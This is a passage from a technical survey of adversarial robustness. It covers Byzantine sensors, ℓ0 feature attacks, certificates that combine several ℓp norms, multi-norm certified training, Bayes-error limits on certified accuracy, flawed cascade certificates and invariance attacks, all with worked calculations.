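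*Byzantine Attacks in RIS-Enhanced Cooperative Spectrum Sensing* (2025) applies this model to radios that jointly check whether a channel is free, where each compromised radio independently distorts its own result.

### Hostile sensors that know the truth

An attacker may know more than the sensors it has captured. Ren, Yan and Mo (2018), in *Binary Hypothesis Testing With Byzantine Sensors*, suggest that it could set up a sensor network of its own. Suppose every hostile sensor knows whether the signal is present and always reports the opposite. The centre then receives a 1 with probability $(1-\rho)p_d$ when the signal is present and $\rho+(1-\rho)p_f$ when it is absent. These are equal when

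$$\rho^*=\frac{p_d-p_f}{1+p_d-p_f}.$$

A smaller fraction cannot blind the centre. The honest sensors create a difference of $(1-\rho)(p_d-p_f)$ between the two probabilities, and the hostile ones can offset at most $\rho$ of it. (This is a direct calculation from the definitions.)

| $p_d$ | $p_f$ | Blinding fraction, own reading only | Blinding fraction, truth known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 50% | 44% |
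| 0.7 | 0.3 | 50% | 29% |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 50% | 2% |

Knowing the truth helps the attackers only a little when the sensors are accurate, because they can already infer most of it from their own readings. It helps far more when the sensors are barely better than a coin toss, in which case one attacker who knows the truth cancels out about 50 honest sensors.

Knowing the truth also helps attackers who are too few to blind the centre. With 100 sensors, $p_d=0.9$, $p_f=0.1$ and a 40% chance that each sensor is hostile, the centre's lowest possible error is about 5% if the hostile sensors flip their own readings and about 21% if they know the truth.

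### Sensors that report many times

*The Internet of Things* (2018), an overview of attacks on sensor networks, cites a result that attackers need at least half of the sensors when each sensor observes a vector. The formula for $\rho^*$ explains why this is so much higher than the 2% above. If each sensor sends a long record of readings and the same sensors stay hostile throughout, $p_d-p_f$ becomes the total variation distance between an honest sensor's records with and without the signal. That distance approaches 1 as the record grows, so the blinding fraction approaches one half.

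For sensors with $p_d=0.51$ and $p_f=0.49$, the blinding fraction is 2% with one reading per sensor, about 14% with 100, and about 49% with 10,000. At 10,000 readings, one honest sensor's record is nearly enough to decide between the two hypotheses, so each compromised sensor cancels only about one honest sensor.

In the extreme case, every honest sensor has the correct answer. *Capacity of Cooperative Fusion in the Presence of Byzantine Sensors*, by Kosut and Tong, models sensors that already share a message and only have to deliver it to the centre. If half of them are hostile, they can behave exactly as honest sensors would with a different message, so the centre cannot tell which half is hostile. The formula gives the same fraction, one half, when $p_d=1$ and $p_f=0$.

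Kosut and Tong prove that if fewer than half of the sensors are hostile, the centre can receive the message as fast as if every sensor were honest. One sensor sends a piece of the message. The centre then sorts all possible pieces into bins at random, asks other randomly chosen sensors which bin the true piece is in, and accepts the piece it received if more than half of the answers match that piece's bin. It has to sort the pieces again each time, because a hostile sensor that knew the bins in advance could send a false piece from the right bin.

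Ren and colleagues study how much this kind of protection reduces performance when nobody attacks. In their model, the hostile sensors can coordinate and have access to the truth. The centre takes repeated measurements, so its error falls exponentially with time. They compare the rate at which the error falls without an attack and under the worst attack. In general, improving one rate means accepting a lower value of the other, and they derive the exact limits of this trade-off. But if the measurements are Gaussian and the signal changes only their mean, one detector achieves the best possible rate in both situations.

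### When each side anticipates the other

A sensor that always sends false reports is easy to recognise in a long record, so attackers may do better by falsifying only some of the reports. The centre's best rule then depends on how often attackers are expected to falsify them. Kallas's thesis, *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025), treats this as a game and looks for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own. The research appears to be several years older than the 2025 posting.

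In games with 20 sensors that each err 10% of the time, the outcome depends on the number of hostile sensors and the number of observations:

| Observations | 6 hostile | 8 hostile | 9 hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | fixed strategies | random strategies | fixed strategies |
| 10 | fixed strategies | random strategies | random strategies |

Where the table has "random strategies", no pair of fixed strategies is stable. The attackers can exploit a fixed rule, and the centre can adapt to a fixed rate of lying. Testing the centre against only one fixed lying strategy can therefore make it look safer than it is.

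### Rewriting a limited number of features

An $\ell_0$ attack can change a limited number of coordinates, each to any value. It corresponds to a team of attackers who each control one coordinate, where the team chooses its members after seeing the input. *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2021) determines how many coordinates such an attacker needs when the data come from two Gaussian classes.

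The simplest case is the earlier Gaussian task without its strong feature. Only the $d$ weak features remain, each with mean $cy/\sqrt d$ for a constant $c$. The total evidence stays the same as $d$ grows, but each feature carries less of it. With $c=2$ and $d=10{,}000$, as before, the sign of the features' sum predicts the wrong label 2.3% of the time without an attack.

The attacker can defeat this sum by changing one feature to minus a million. The same attack works against every linear classifier that uses the features at all. Delgosha and colleagues therefore use truncation: if the attacker can change $k$ features, the classifier drops the $k$ largest and $k$ smallest values and adds up the rest. This removes any extreme value the attacker inserts, and a value moderate enough to remain has little effect on the sum.

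They prove that the truncated sum of the altered input differs from the plain sum of the original by at most $8k$ times the largest absolute value in the original. For Gaussian features, that largest value grows like $\sqrt{\log d}$, while the mean and spread of the sum grow like $\sqrt d$. If $k$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{d/\log d}$, the attack's effect on the sum therefore becomes negligible, and the robust error approaches the error without an attack.

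This result applies to very large $d$. For $d=10{,}000$ the error is easy to calculate. The worst attack on class $+1$ replaces the $k$ largest values with huge negative ones. The classifier drops these fakes along with the $k$ largest remaining values, so the sum loses its top $2k$ genuine values. The table compares truncation with a majority vote over the signs of the features, which is how a centre would combine one-bit reports from equally good sensors.

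| Features rewritten | Error with truncation | Error with majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 5.7% |
| 10 | 9% | 8% |
| 20 | 21% | 12% |
| 40 | 58% | 21% |
| 80 | 98% | 50% |

These figures are direct calculations, not published results. The majority vote ignores how large each value is, so its error never falls below about 5.5%, however many features there are, but a rewritten feature can change only one vote. At this size, truncation is the better defence only against a handful of changes.

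### An attack that erases the evidence

No classifier can do much better than guess once $k$ is well above $\sqrt d$. Delgosha and colleagues prove this with an attack that makes the two classes look the same one feature at a time. For an input of class $+1$, it leaves negative values alone. It keeps a positive value $x$ with a probability equal to the density of $x$ in class $-1$ divided by its density in class $+1$. Otherwise it replaces the value with a random number between $-1$ and $1$. For class $-1$ it does the same with the signs reversed. (The paper's printed definition swaps the probabilities of keeping and replacing, but its later formula requires this version.)

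In the running example, a value of 1 is kept with probability 96% and a value of 3 with probability 89%. At every point, the density of the kept values follows the lower of the two classes' densities. This holds for both classes, and the replacements are also the same for both, so the resulting values carry no information about the label.

On average this attack rewrites 1.6% of the features, or 160 out of 10,000. The share of features it has to rewrite equals the total variation distance between one feature's distributions in the two classes. This distance is proportional to $1/\sqrt d$, so the number of changes across all $d$ features is proportional to $\sqrt d$. Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2022), in *Binary Classification Under ℓ0 Attacks for General Noise Distribution*, extend both the defence and the attack to many other kinds of noise and find the same threshold.

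The attacker can halve the number of changes needed, to about 80, by moving both classes to the average of their two distributions. A budget of 100 changes is almost always enough for this, and no classifier then has an error below about 49%. The majority vote also reaches 50% error at 80 changes, so for 10,000 features the limit is close to $\sqrt d=100$. Truncation fails earlier, at about 36 changes, because of a weakness specific to that method.

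### Features of unequal strength

When some features are stronger than others, the attacker should erase the strongest first. If feature $i$ has mean $ym_i$ and standard deviation 1, it contributes $m_i^2$ to the total evidence. Erasing it takes a number of changes roughly proportional to $m_i$ on average, because the attack usually leaves a weak feature unchanged. Each change therefore removes an amount of evidence roughly proportional to $m_i$. Delgosha and colleagues counter this attack with a classifier that ignores the strongest features and applies truncation to the others. For independent features, they prove that its error approaches the optimal loss as $d$ grows. For correlated features, such as neighbouring pixels, they have upper and lower bounds that do not match.

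One of their examples has a single feature with mean $d^{-1/3}$ among others with means close to $d^{-1/2}$. With a million features, these means are 0.01 and about 0.001. Their guarantee covers budgets up to almost $d^{1/3}$ if the classifier keeps the stronger feature, and up to almost $d^{1/2}$ if the classifier drops it. The guarantees differ because their bound multiplies the budget $k$ by the largest contribution of any feature. The truncated sum would withstand nearly $d^{1/2}$ changes with or without the stronger feature, because one feature of this size can barely change the sum. Ignoring strong features matters more when there are many of them.

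Another example has no sharp threshold. It divides the features into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and every block carries the same total evidence. The small blocks consist of strong features and are cheap to erase. The large blocks consist of weak features and are expensive. An attacker with a budget of about $d^a$ can erase the blocks with up to roughly $d^{2a}$ features, which is a share $2a$ of all the blocks. With the total evidence set to 1, the optimal loss for large $d$ is

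$$\Phi\big(-\sqrt{1-2a}\big)\qquad\text{for }0\le a\le\tfrac12 .$$

(The paper prints this example without the square root, which contradicts its own general formula.)

| Budget | Optimal loss for large $d$ |
|---|---|
| no attack | 16% |
| $d^{0.1}$ | 19% |
| $d^{0.25}$ | 24% |
| $d^{0.4}$ | 33% |
| $d^{0.5}$ or more | 50% |

Robustness also lowers clean accuracy here. A classifier designed for a budget of $d^{0.25}$ must ignore half of the blocks, so its error is about 24% even without an attack. With equally strong features, robustness does not lower clean accuracy for large $d$, because truncation handles any budget well below $\sqrt d$ without ignoring a feature, and no method helps against budgets well above $\sqrt d$.

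### Why one limit is a half and the other a square root

The two limits come from the same calculation but differ in how much evidence each part of the input carries. Suppose a centre has 10,000 sensors with $p_d=0.51$ and $p_f=0.49$. A majority vote of honest sensors is wrong 2.3% of the time, so their combined evidence is about as strong as that of the 10,000 features above. The formula for informed liars gives a blinding fraction of just under 2%, or 196 sensors, which is about $2\sqrt d$. More generally, if $p_d-p_f=c/\sqrt d$, about $c\sqrt d$ informed liars are enough to blind the centre. If $p_d=0.9$ and $p_f=0.1$ regardless of the number of sensors, the attackers need 44% of them.

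The rest of the difference comes from what the attacker knows. The table gives the share of one-bit reports that the attackers must control or alter to blind a centre with many sensors.

| What the attackers know and choose | $p_d=0.9$, $p_f=0.1$ | $p_d=0.51$, $p_f=0.49$ |
|---|---|---|
| each knows only its own reading | 50% | 50% |
| they know the truth, but which sensors are hostile is fixed | 44% | 2% |
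| they see every reading and then choose which to alter | 40% | 1% |

The last row is $(p_d-p_f)/2$, by the same argument as the 80 changes above. An attacker who chooses sensors after they take their readings needs fewer of them, because some sensors chosen beforehand read the wrong answer anyway. In the first column, 44% of the sensors are hostile, but only 90% of those have a correct reading to reverse, so the reversed correct readings make up 40% of all reports.

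The number of attackers a system can tolerate depends on whether its additional inputs bring new evidence or divide the existing evidence. Adding independent sensors of the same quality raises that number in proportion to the number of sensors. Dividing a fixed amount of evidence among more features raises it only in proportion to the square root of the number of features. A system with four times as many features therefore tolerates changes to twice as many of them, which is half the original fraction.

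## What certificates can guarantee against several attackers

A certificate for an image classifier usually covers a ball in one norm. For example, a proof might show that no change of Euclidean length 0.5 or less alters a network's answer on a particular photograph. If an attacker is instead limited in how much they can change any one pixel, the proof still covers some of their possible changes, because a bound in one norm implies a bound in every other.

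### Converting a radius from one norm to another

For an alteration $\delta$ with $d$ coordinates and any $p<q$,

$$\|\delta\|_q\;\le\;\|\delta\|_p\;\le\;d^{\,1/p-1/q}\,\|\delta\|_q .$$

An $\ell_2$ certificate of radius $r$ therefore covers all $\ell_1$ attacks up to $r$ and all $\ell_\infty$ attacks up to $r/\sqrt d$. For a CIFAR-10 image, with $d=3{,}072$, the inequalities give these radii:

| Certificate | Covers $\ell_1$ up to | Covers $\ell_2$ up to | Covers $\ell_\infty$ up to |
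|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$, radius 1 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.08/255 |
| $\ell_2$, radius 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.3/255 |
| $\ell_\infty$, radius 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 8/255 |

A certificate by itself guarantees robustness only to the set of perturbations it was proved for. For example, a proof against $\ell_\infty$ changes of 8/255 covers almost none of the changes an $\ell_1$ attacker would choose, because that attacker makes large changes to a few pixels.

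The conversion weakens a certificate less when the input has few coordinates. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) certifies language models that detect attacks in network traffic. It uses randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of the input and returns the most common answer. This gives certificates with $\ell_2$ radii, which must be converted to cover attackers with $\ell_\infty$ limits. With one model on one data set, 76.2% of inputs were correctly classified and certified at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.05, and 69.4% at 0.187, the radius that covers the $\ell_\infty$ limit. The larger radius is $\sqrt{14}\approx3.7$ times the smaller, the factor the inequality gives for 14 coordinates. For a CIFAR-10 image the factor would be about 55.

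Certifying robustness to $\ell_\infty$ attacks directly would avoid the conversion, but smoothing does this poorly. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) does so for photographs and describes the resulting radii as inherently small for theoretical reasons.

### What two certificates imply together

Suppose a classifier has certificates against an $\ell_1$ attacker of radius $\epsilon_1$ and an $\ell_\infty$ attacker of radius $\epsilon_\infty$, and neither ball contains the other. An $\ell_p$ attacker with $1<p<\infty$ can choose perturbations outside both balls. *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$* (Croce and Hein, 2019) derives the radius of the largest $\ell_p$ ball that the two certificates guarantee.

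For an arbitrary classifier, the guaranteed radius is

$$\left(\epsilon_\infty^{\,p}+\frac{(\epsilon_1-\epsilon_\infty)^p}{(d-1)^{p-1}}\right)^{1/p}.$$

An alteration falls outside both certificates only if it exceeds both limits. The shortest way to reach both limits is to change one coordinate by $\epsilon_\infty$ and spread the remaining $\epsilon_1-\epsilon_\infty$ evenly over the other coordinates.

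For a linear classifier the two certificates guarantee much more. As the discussion of shared budgets explained, a linear classifier that resists both attackers also resists every alteration in the convex hull of their two balls. The largest $\ell_p$ ball inside this hull has radius

$$\frac{\epsilon_1}{\left(\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty-\alpha+\alpha^q\right)^{1/q}},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1,$$

where $\alpha$ is the fractional part of $\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty$. When $\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty$ is a whole number and $p=2$, this is simply $\sqrt{\epsilon_1\epsilon_\infty}$.

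The first section's three attackers on three brightness values had limits of 9 in $\ell_1$, 7 in $\ell_2$ and 5 in $\ell_\infty$. Here $\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty=1.8$ and $\alpha=0.8$, so the $\ell_2$ radius inside the hull is $9/\sqrt{1.8-0.8+0.64}\approx7.03$. A linear classifier that resists the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ attackers therefore resists the $\ell_2$ attacker too. The change $(2,-3,6)$, which only the $\ell_2$ attacker could make, shows why:

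$$(2,-3,6)=\tfrac34\left(\tfrac83,-4,5\right)+\tfrac14\,(0,0,9).$$

The first vector on the right is within the $\ell_\infty$ limit and the second is within the $\ell_1$ limit, so their mixture lies in the hull.

| Input | $\ell_1$ radius | $\ell_\infty$ radius | $\ell_2$ radius, any classifier | $\ell_2$ radius, linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| three brightness values | 9 | 5 | 5.7 | 7.03 |
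| MNIST | 1 | 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.316 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 2/255 | 0.037 | 0.125 |
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 8/255 | 0.22 | 0.61 |

The radius for linear classifiers does not depend on the number of coordinates, while the radius for arbitrary classifiers shrinks as that number grows. The largest possible ratio between them is about 3.8 for MNIST and 5.3 for CIFAR-10. Even the larger radius may be too small to cover an $\ell_2$ attacker. The last row uses the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ limits from *S2O*, which also set an $\ell_2$ limit of 1.5, so a defender in that setting would need a separate $\ell_2$ certificate.

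### Extending the argument to neural networks

Many neural networks are piecewise linear. A ReLU network alternates linear layers with a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. This divides the space of inputs into convex regions with flat sides, and the network is linear inside each region. If the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ balls around an input both fit inside its region, so does their convex hull, and the argument for linear classifiers applies there.

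Croce and Hein turn this into a certificate. For a correctly classified input, they measure the distance to the nearest side of its region and to the nearest decision boundary, once in $\ell_1$ and once in $\ell_\infty$. They then put the smaller distance in each norm into the convex-hull formula. A pair of ordinary certificates is not enough for this step, because if the balls cross into other regions, proving robustness in both balls guarantees only the smaller radius that holds for arbitrary classifiers.

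They then trained networks to push region sides and decision boundaries away from the training images in both norms, and certified these networks with existing verifiers. The table gives their 2019 results against the union of $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

| Data set | Limits ($\ell_1$, $\ell_2$, $\ell_\infty$) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
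| MNIST | 1, 0.3, 0.1 | 97.0% | 87.6% | 79.2% |
| German traffic signs | 3, 0.2, 4/255 | 84.0% | 48.4% | 47.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2, 0.1, 2/255 | 53.0% | 36.2% | 35.4% |

On traffic signs and CIFAR-10, the attacks succeeded on nearly every image that lacked a certificate, so better proofs could have raised the certified accuracy of these networks by less than one point. Most of the other training methods in the comparison had zero or near-zero certified accuracy against the union. One of them, training against attacks in all three norms, produced a network that kept 95.1% accuracy under attack on MNIST but had no certificates.

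*Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) cites the hull as a reason to train only against the two extreme norms, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$. This reasoning does not guarantee robustness for a network that is not linear across the whole hull. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks* (2025) applies the idea to an attacker who can rewrite up to $t$ pixels. The hull of this attack consists of all images whose pixel changes add up to at most $t$, where each change is measured as a fraction of the largest change possible in that direction.

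### Training networks for certificates in several norms

*Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) introduces CURE, a family of training methods that builds on interval bound propagation. This technique starts with a box around the input and computes lower and upper bounds on every value in the network, one layer at a time. The network's answer is certified if the lower bound on the correct class's score is above the upper bound on every other class's score.

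During training, CURE finds a damaging perturbation and passes only a small box around it through the network. This does not prove robustness, but it gives more accurate networks than training on the full box. A separate verifier produces the certificates after training. The simplest versions of CURE add the losses for $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks, take the larger of the two, or use one attack on half of each batch and the other on the rest.

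Jiang and colleagues analyse the trade-off between two attackers, $q$ and $r$, by splitting the union error. If $r$ is the attacker who causes more errors, then

$$R_{\text{union}}(f)=R_r(f)+R_{\text{align}}(f),$$

where $R_{\text{align}}$ is the share of inputs on which the classifier resists $r$ but not $q$. (The printed definition requires only that some alteration by $r$ leave the answer correct, but the equation needs all of them to.) As in the first section's example of 100 signs, this second term is zero when $r$ succeeds on every input where $q$ does.

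They also prove an upper bound on the union error that depends on how the safety margins against the two attackers vary across inputs. Two refined versions of CURE therefore try to make these margins similar on inputs that already pass the interval test. CURE-Scratch does this from the start of training, while CURE-Finetune does it briefly on a network already trained for $\ell_\infty$ alone. CURE-Scratch also mixes in updates from ordinary training, but only in layers where they point in a similar direction to the robust updates.

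The table compares single-norm training with the CURE version that had the highest union accuracy on each data set. All columns after "clean" give certified accuracy. TinyImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes.

| Data set and limits ($\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$, $\ell_1$) | Training | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_1$ | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (0.3, 1, 2) | $\ell_\infty$ only | 98.7% | 92.1% | 69.6% | 38.9% | 38.5% |
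| | $\ell_2$ only | 99.4% | 0.0% | 94.5% | 94.7% | 0.0% |
| | CURE-Scratch | 98.0% | 89.4% | 85.9% | 71.5% | 70.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (8/255, 0.5, 1) | $\ell_\infty$ only | 51.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| | $\ell_2$ only | 78.6% | 0.0% | 56.5% | 75.8% | 0.0% |
| | CURE-Finetune | 40.2% | 30.2% | 30.8% | 34.8% | 29.3% |
| TinyImageNet (1/255, 36/255, 72/255) | $\ell_\infty$ only | 28.3% | 19.4% | 19.4% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
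| | $\ell_2$ only | 36.2% | 2.9% | 30.6% | 23.5% | 2.9% |
| | CURE-Random | 30.5% | 25.9% | 28.2% | 23.5% | 23.5% |

Union accuracy is 32.0, 25.8 and 10.6 percentage points higher than with $\ell_\infty$ training. The wording of the paper's abstract makes these gains look like the accuracies themselves. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy falls from 51.8% to 40.2% as union accuracy rises. CURE-Scratch loses less clean accuracy, with 49.5% clean accuracy and 26.3% union accuracy.

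In every CIFAR-10 network they trained, the union accuracy is at most four points below the accuracy in the weakest norm, so $R_{\text{align}}$ is small even for the network trained on $\ell_\infty$ alone. Most of CURE's gain comes from raising accuracy in the weakest norm from 3.8% to 30.2%, and little comes from making the attackers succeed on the same images.

The analysis also does not prove that any trade-off is unavoidable, because the split of the union error holds for every classifier and the theorem gives only an upper bound on that error. The earlier computations on CIFAR-10 training images suggest that an ideal classifier could resist all three attackers on nearly all of those images.

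Networks trained for several norms also did better against some attacks they were not trained against. On CIFAR-10, the average certified accuracy over three combinations of rotation, shearing, scaling and changes in contrast and brightness was 28.1% after $\ell_\infty$ training and 34.9% after training with the version of CURE that adds the two losses.

These figures date from 2024, and training for several certificates at once has not become standard practice. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) considers only $\ell_\infty$ attacks and describes this as standard in certified training. Uncertified models have a similar weakness. *Auto-ART* (2026) found that the accuracy of ten such models dropped by an average of 23.5 points when the test changed from $\ell_\infty$ attacks to the worst of several norms.

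### Does Bayes error cap certified accuracy?

The best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for $\ell_\infty$ attacks of radius 2/255 rose slowly, from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023. Zhang and Sun (2024) argue in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* that the data themselves limit certified accuracy, and they calculate the limit as 67.49%.

The Bayes error is the lowest error any classifier can reach when nobody attacks. It is above zero when the same image could belong to more than one class. Zhang and Sun point out that people who relabelled CIFAR-10 images disagreed on over a third of them. They estimate the Bayes errors of CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST at between 3.1% and 5.2%. They argue that requiring robustness should raise the minimum error, because the classifier must then give every point near an image the same class as that image, and the areas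 around images of different classes can overlap.

Their calculation has four steps.

1. They estimate how each class is distributed by placing a smooth bump of probability on every image in the data set and adding the bumps up. This is called kernel density estimation.
2. They move every input to a random point within the attacker's reach, which blurs the distributions.
3. They find the likeliest class at each point of the blurred distribution. A point counts as an error if the attacker could move it to a point with a different likeliest class.
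4. At the remaining points, they count the probability of all classes other than the likeliest.

For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the errors add up to 32.51%, which leaves 67.49%.

This is an estimate and not a proven ceiling, because the method lets the attacker act twice. Step 2 moves each input at random, and step 3 then requires the moved input to withstand a further attack. Suppose one class is spread evenly between −1 and −0.5 and the other between 0.5 and 1, and the attacker can shift an input by up to 0.4. A classifier with its threshold at 0 makes no errors, since no input can cross from one side to the other. The formula nevertheless gives an error of 5%. Blurring moves some inputs of the second class to between 0.1 and 0.3, where a further shift can take them to points at which the first class is likelier. (This example is a direct calculation from their formula, not a published result.)

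The density estimate is a second source of uncertainty, because wider bumps in it make the classes overlap more and lower the ceiling. An $\ell_\infty$ change of 2/255 has a Euclidean length of at most 0.43, and Dai and colleagues found an optimal loss of 0 on the CIFAR-10 training images at a length of 2.0. The missing 32.51% therefore depends on what the method assumes about images between the training images, not on conflicts among the training images themselves. An optimal loss of 0 on a sample is weak evidence about all photographs, so the true ceiling could still be below 100%, but neither calculation gives its value.

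Neither of the multi-norm results above is a fair test of the 67.49% estimate. Croce and Hein's network is certified robust on 35.4% of CIFAR-10 images with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 2/255, but it must also withstand two other attackers. The CURE comparison's $\ell_\infty$ network is certified robust on 36.3%, but with a limit of 8/255. A fair test would be a later network certified for $\ell_\infty$ alone at 2/255. If such a network were certified robust on more than 67.49% of images, the estimate would be too low, but this would not contradict any theorem about optimal loss.

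Adding attackers cannot raise the true ceiling, because every alteration that was possible before is still possible. In Zhang and Sun's experiments, the estimated ceiling fell steadily as the radius grew, for both $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks. But their method would handle a union of attacks badly, because step 2 picks a random point from the attackers' combined set. For CIFAR-10, the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 2/255 has more than $10^{1900}$ times the volume of the $\ell_1$ ball of radius 2. Practically every random point would come from the $\ell_\infty$ ball, so the estimate would not account for the $\ell_1$ attacker. The conflict tests for the optimal loss do not have this problem, because they depend only on whether an alteration is possible.

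Weakening the robustness requirement can raise the ceiling. In a follow-up, *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, Zhang and Sun (2024) accept a classifier's answer on an input if at most a share $\kappa$ of the surrounding alterations changes it. They prove that the ceiling rises with $\kappa$, and that on the inputs that pass, the best classifier under this rule still resists every alteration within a smaller radius. The rule suits random disturbances, such as sensor noise, but an attacker can still search for the few alterations that change the answer and use them.

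### Why certified specialists cannot simply be chained

A defender might train one certified network per attacker and combine them. One popular design, the cascade, runs certified classifiers in a fixed order. It returns the answer of the first one that certifies the input, along with that classifier's certificate. If none does, it returns the last classifier's answer without a certificate.

Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, prove that the cascade's certificate can be false even when every member's certificate is true, and even against a single attacker. The reason is that an alteration can change which member answers. Their counterexample requires two nearby inputs, $x$ and $x'$:

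| | First classifier | Second classifier | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| at $x$ | no certificate | answer $y$, certified | answer $y$, certified |
| at $x'$ | answer $y'$, certified | answer $y$, no certificate | answer $y'$, certified |

For example, suppose inputs are numbers and an attacker can shift them by up to 1. The cascade uses the first classifier's answer if that classifier can certify it, and otherwise uses the second's. The first classifier answers "stop" above 0 and "go" below, and the second answers "stop" above 2 and "go" below. Each can certify its answer when the input is more than 1 from its threshold. At 0.5, the first classifier is too close to its threshold, so the cascade returns the second's certified "go". If the attacker shifts the input to 1.2, the first classifier can certify "stop", so the cascade changes its answer within the radius it certified.

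Mangal and colleagues designed an attack that exploits this and ran it on published cascades of two to seven networks. On MNIST, with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.1, one cascade had a claimed certified accuracy of 96.33%. The attack succeeded on 88.71% of the inputs with these certificates and reduced accuracy to 11.17%. The best single network in that cascade had a valid certified accuracy of 95.54%. The attack did less damage on CIFAR-10, where a cascade of small networks had a claimed certified accuracy of 56.65% at 2/255 and kept an accuracy of 50.13% under attack. The best single network had a certified accuracy of 46.43%, which is proven, while a stronger attack might lower the cascade's 50.13% further.

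No method of combining one specialist per attacker can always work. In the earlier example with the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), where attacker A shifts points horizontally and attacker B shifts them vertically, each specialist has a certified accuracy of 100%, but the optimal loss against the union of the attacks is one half. So any cascade, vote or router built from these specialists can validly certify correct answers on at most half of the inputs.

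Mangal and colleagues propose weighted voting as a sound alternative to cascades. Each classifier votes for a label, and the label with the most votes wins. The vote is certified if the winning label's certified votes outnumber all uncertified votes plus the certified votes for any other single label. This is safe because only uncertified classifiers can change their vote within the radius. In their example, each of three classifiers is certified and correct on 50 of 100 inputs. Two of the three are certified and correct on each of the first 75 inputs, so the vote is certified and correct on those 75.

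Applying the same rule to each attacker separately gives a certificate against the union, but this cannot work if every member is a specialist certified against only one attacker. When A attacks, only A's specialist is sure to keep its answer, so it needs more than half of the votes. B's specialist also needs more than half when B attacks, and they cannot both have it. With three attackers, the vote works if each of three members is certified against a different pair. Whichever attacker acts, two of the three members keep their answers, and if those answers are correct, so is the majority vote. (This extension follows from the voting rule and is not in the paper.) The guarantee fails if attackers alter the same input in turn, because no member is certified against the combined alteration.

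Another option is to let members decline to answer. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) analyses a cascade of this kind and bounds how often an attacker can get a wrong answer from it. The bound applies to the whole distribution of inputs, so it does not certify the answer on any particular input.

### When the altered input really belongs to another class

A constant answer is useful only while the correct answer also stays the same. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies two attackers who exploit opposite mistakes. The sensitivity attacker changes the model's answer without changing the true class, and the invariance attacker does the reverse. For example, the invariance attacker can redraw about 20 pixels to turn a handwritten 3 into a 5 that the model still classifies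 as a 3.

Their argument concerns the choice of radius. Let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that turns $x$ into an example of another class, as judged by people. Larger changes can preserve the class, as with the slightly rotated sign. For example, shifting a digit a little can be a larger change in $\ell_2$ than adding the strokes that turn a 3 into a 5. If the defender requires a constant answer only up to a radius below $\varepsilon^*(x)$, the model may still misclassify the shifted digit, but if the radius is above $\varepsilon^*(x)$, a model that meets the requirement must misclassify the new 5.

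A single radius around $x$ rules out both mistakes only if every input of the same class is closer to $x$ than every input of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance with this property for all inputs is as hard as solving the classification task. With such a distance and one labelled example per class, a program could classify any input perfectly by giving it the class of the nearest example.

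To test whether this matters at radii in common use, they used a program to alter 100 MNIST test images. For each image, the program searched for a similar image of another digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and moved the original towards it within the norm limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled 100 images each, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

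| Attack | Share of images with a new label |
|---|---|
| none | 0% |
| $\ell_0$, automatic (about 26 pixels on average) | 55% |
| $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.4, by hand | 88% |

They then ran a published network with a certified accuracy of 87% at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered images for that limit, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but the new human labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-altered images, its answers matched the human labels 12% of the time, about the same as random guessing among ten digits. The certificate was mathematically correct, but the set it covered included images of other digits.

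Uncertified defences had the same problem. On the successful $\ell_0$ images, an ordinary network agreed with people 80% of the time, while five robust ones agreed between 27% and 58% of the time. Networks trained to withstand larger changes agreed less often. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training raised agreement, though networks trained this way against large $\ell_\infty$ changes still did worse than the ordinary one.

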